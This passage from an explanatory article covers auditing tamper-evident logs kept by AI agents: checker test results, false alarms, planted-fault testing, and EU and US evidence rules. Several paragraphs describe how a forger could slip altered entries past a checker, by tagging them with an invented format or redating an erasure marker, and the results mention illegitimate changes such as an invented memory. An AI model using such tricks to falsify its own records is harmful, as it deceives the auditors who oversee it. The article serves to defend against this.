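The rule catches a claimed time that is too early but accepts one that is later than the authenticated time. This suits a dispute about priority, in which each side wants an early date. But a company accused of copying wants a late date for its rival's material. If the company claimed that the seminar notes arrived on 5 March, after it had the method, the rule would accept this even if the gateway's log gave 27 February. Some of the test's other checks compare events with authenticated records and might catch the lie. In a copying dispute, the auditor should require the two times to agree within the clocks' margin of error.

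He and Yu tried their program on 1,152 held-out cases, which they had not used for calibration:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Standard: legitimate changes | 240 |
| Standard: illegitimate changes | 240 |
| Standard: missing evidence | 96 |
| A single isolated fault | 480 |
| Several faults at once | 96 |

The program gave the expected verdict every time, including on all 576 standard cases. A second program, which checked only whether a change had valid credentials and followed from the previous state, accepted 80% of the illegitimate changes. It had no rules about content, so it missed changes such as an invented memory.

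He and Yu say these results establish only "synthetic conformance". Their own software generated the cases and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its specification, but not how it would perform on records from real agents or whether it would beat another system with similar rules. The 576 standard cases also have limited variety, because they consist of 24 kinds of change applied to each of 24 starting points.

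### False alarms

Suppose the company's recorder gained a field for the model's version on 1 March, and the auditor's checker rejects every entry from before that date. The entries may still be genuine, because the checker may be hashing the wrong set of fields. The documentation of *waxseal* describes a similar failure in beads, a memory tool for AI agents. In August 2026 a release of beads accidentally changed its database format. When the developers went back to the old version, it would not open the new database, and the only workaround was to turn off the safety check entirely.

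Waxseal's checker reports an entry in an unknown format as "unverifiable" instead of "broken". The distinction is sensible, but a forger could probably exploit it by altering an entry and labelling it with an invented format. According to the documentation, the checker reads the format before it recomputes the digest, so it would report the altered entry as "unverifiable".

The auditor can use the outside heads to tell the two cases apart. The auditor asks the company for the format it used before 1 March and hashes the old entries in that format. If the resulting heads match the witness's, the alarm was false. The company must have documented the format before the dispute, because otherwise it could invent one that converts altered entries back into the original bytes.

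Under Sharif's draft, checkers are to flag any broken link as tampering, although the draft also lists system crashes and storage corruption as possible causes. An auditor should report where the check failed and leave the cause open until someone has investigated. The draft's instructions for keepers are more helpful. Keepers must preserve the broken chain and any data they recover, and after a crash they must add an entry documenting the gap.

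The draft also has keepers break the chain deliberately when someone has personal data erased. The keeper replaces the whole entry with a marker, whose digest does not match the next entry's link. The marker therefore contains the original entry's digest, and checkers accept the break. But nobody can recompute that digest once the original is gone, so the keeper could change the date on the marker and the chain would still reproduce every outside head. A chain that contains only digests of the content avoids this problem.

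Clock corrections can also cause false alarms. Sharif's draft requires each entry's time to be the same as or later than the one before. If the recorder's clock is two seconds fast and a time server corrects it, the next entry may have an earlier time, and an unaltered record will fail the check. Sharif tells operators to raise an alert when a clock has drifted by more than 100 milliseconds, so the auditor can check a backward step against the log of those alerts and corrections. A two-second error doesn't matter in the cathode dispute, but it could if two laboratories had recorded the same idea within the same minute.

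The recorder can also fail to save an entry, and checking the chain does not reveal this. Waxseal counts these failures and distinguishes a count of zero from a missing count, because a company that never counted them cannot say there were none.

### Testing the checker

A faulty checker can also pass a record that it should reject. Waxseal's documentation draws lessons from three flaws made public in 2023 in systemd-journald, the logging service on most Linux computers. Journald can seal its logs with evolving keys. According to the public list of software vulnerabilities, two of the flaws let an attacker change or shorten a sealed log without the check reporting an error, although journald's developers denied that these were security vulnerabilities. Waxseal's checker ties each seal to its position in the log and recomputes the hashes instead of relying on stored ones. It also detects when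 someone has shortened a log along with its seals.

An auditor can find such weaknesses by planting known faults:

1. Take a genuine record and confirm that the checker passes it.
2. Make copies with one fault each: an edit, an insertion, a deletion, a swap, a missing last entry, an unknown format, and a changed date with every later digest recomputed.
3. Confirm that the checker reports each fault at the right entry and for the right reason. The missing last entry and the recomputed digests should fail only against an outside head.
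4. Turn off one check at a time and confirm that the faults it is responsible for now get through.
5. Run the checker on many honest records and count the false alarms.

He and Yu built their 480 single-fault cases for the fourth step. In each case only one check can detect the fault, so turning that check off shows whether it was working. They also tested cases with both a contradiction and missing evidence, to confirm that the verdict was "invalid" and not "indeterminate".

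Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system raised no false alarms in their tampering tests, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many honest records the tests included. A checker that raises no false alarms on 100 honest records could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%.

### What the EU AI Act requires

An audit like this depends on the company having kept a suitable record, which European law only partly requires. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the current text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring while it is in use. The article specifies the logs' contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start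 and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. It mentions neither hashes nor signatures, and an ordinary log file could satisfy its wording. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

The article does not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets two dates:

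| Type of high-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Sharif's draft still says that the logging duty took effect in August 2026 and that Article 12 requires logging to follow recognised standards, but the text of the article contains no such requirement.

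Technical standards could eventually be more specific. Companies that follow the EU's official standards for the Act are presumed to comply with it. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still under development.

The Act's rules on keeping logs may also be too weak for a dispute. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the text, which requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A company that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could delete its record of the seminar notes at the end of August. The Act may not require the company in the cathode dispute to keep logs at all, because a research assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

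The amending regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models to preserve data and documents. The office can also appoint outside auditors for these companies. There are exceptions, such as for products covered by Annex I.

Commercial pressure may lead to the adoption of tamper-evident logs sooner. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz that the voluntary standard AIUC-1 now requires them and that insurers are starting to ask about them. Kuan hopes to sell a witness service, which gives him an interest in making these claims.

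### What courts accept

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a timestamp is qualified if it meets the regulation's technical requirements and comes from a provider that a national supervisory body has approved. Article 41 requires courts to presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct time and that the stamped data has not changed since. If the company had such a stamp from 3 March, the laboratory would have to prove it wrong.

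A court cannot reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the company would have to show that it was reliable. The same probably applies to an OpenTimestamps proof. Even a qualified timestamp covers only the head, so the company still needs the inclusion proof to connect entry 90 to the head.

A 2024 amendment to eIDAS created a similar presumption for qualified electronic ledgers, covering the order of their entries and the integrity of the data. Only approved providers can run these ledgers, so a company's own hash chain does not qualify.

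US federal courts have no equivalent presumption for timestamps. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must produce enough evidence to support a finding that a record is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person's written certification to take the place of a witness for two kinds of evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which a matching hash value can identify as genuine, according to the drafters' notes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

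The qualified person can be an employee of the company that kept the record, so a court could admit a record that the company had rewritten. The laboratory could then use the chain head held by the witness to persuade the court to give the record little weight. Certification settles only whether the record is authentic, so a judge can still exclude its contents on other grounds, such as the rule against hearsay.
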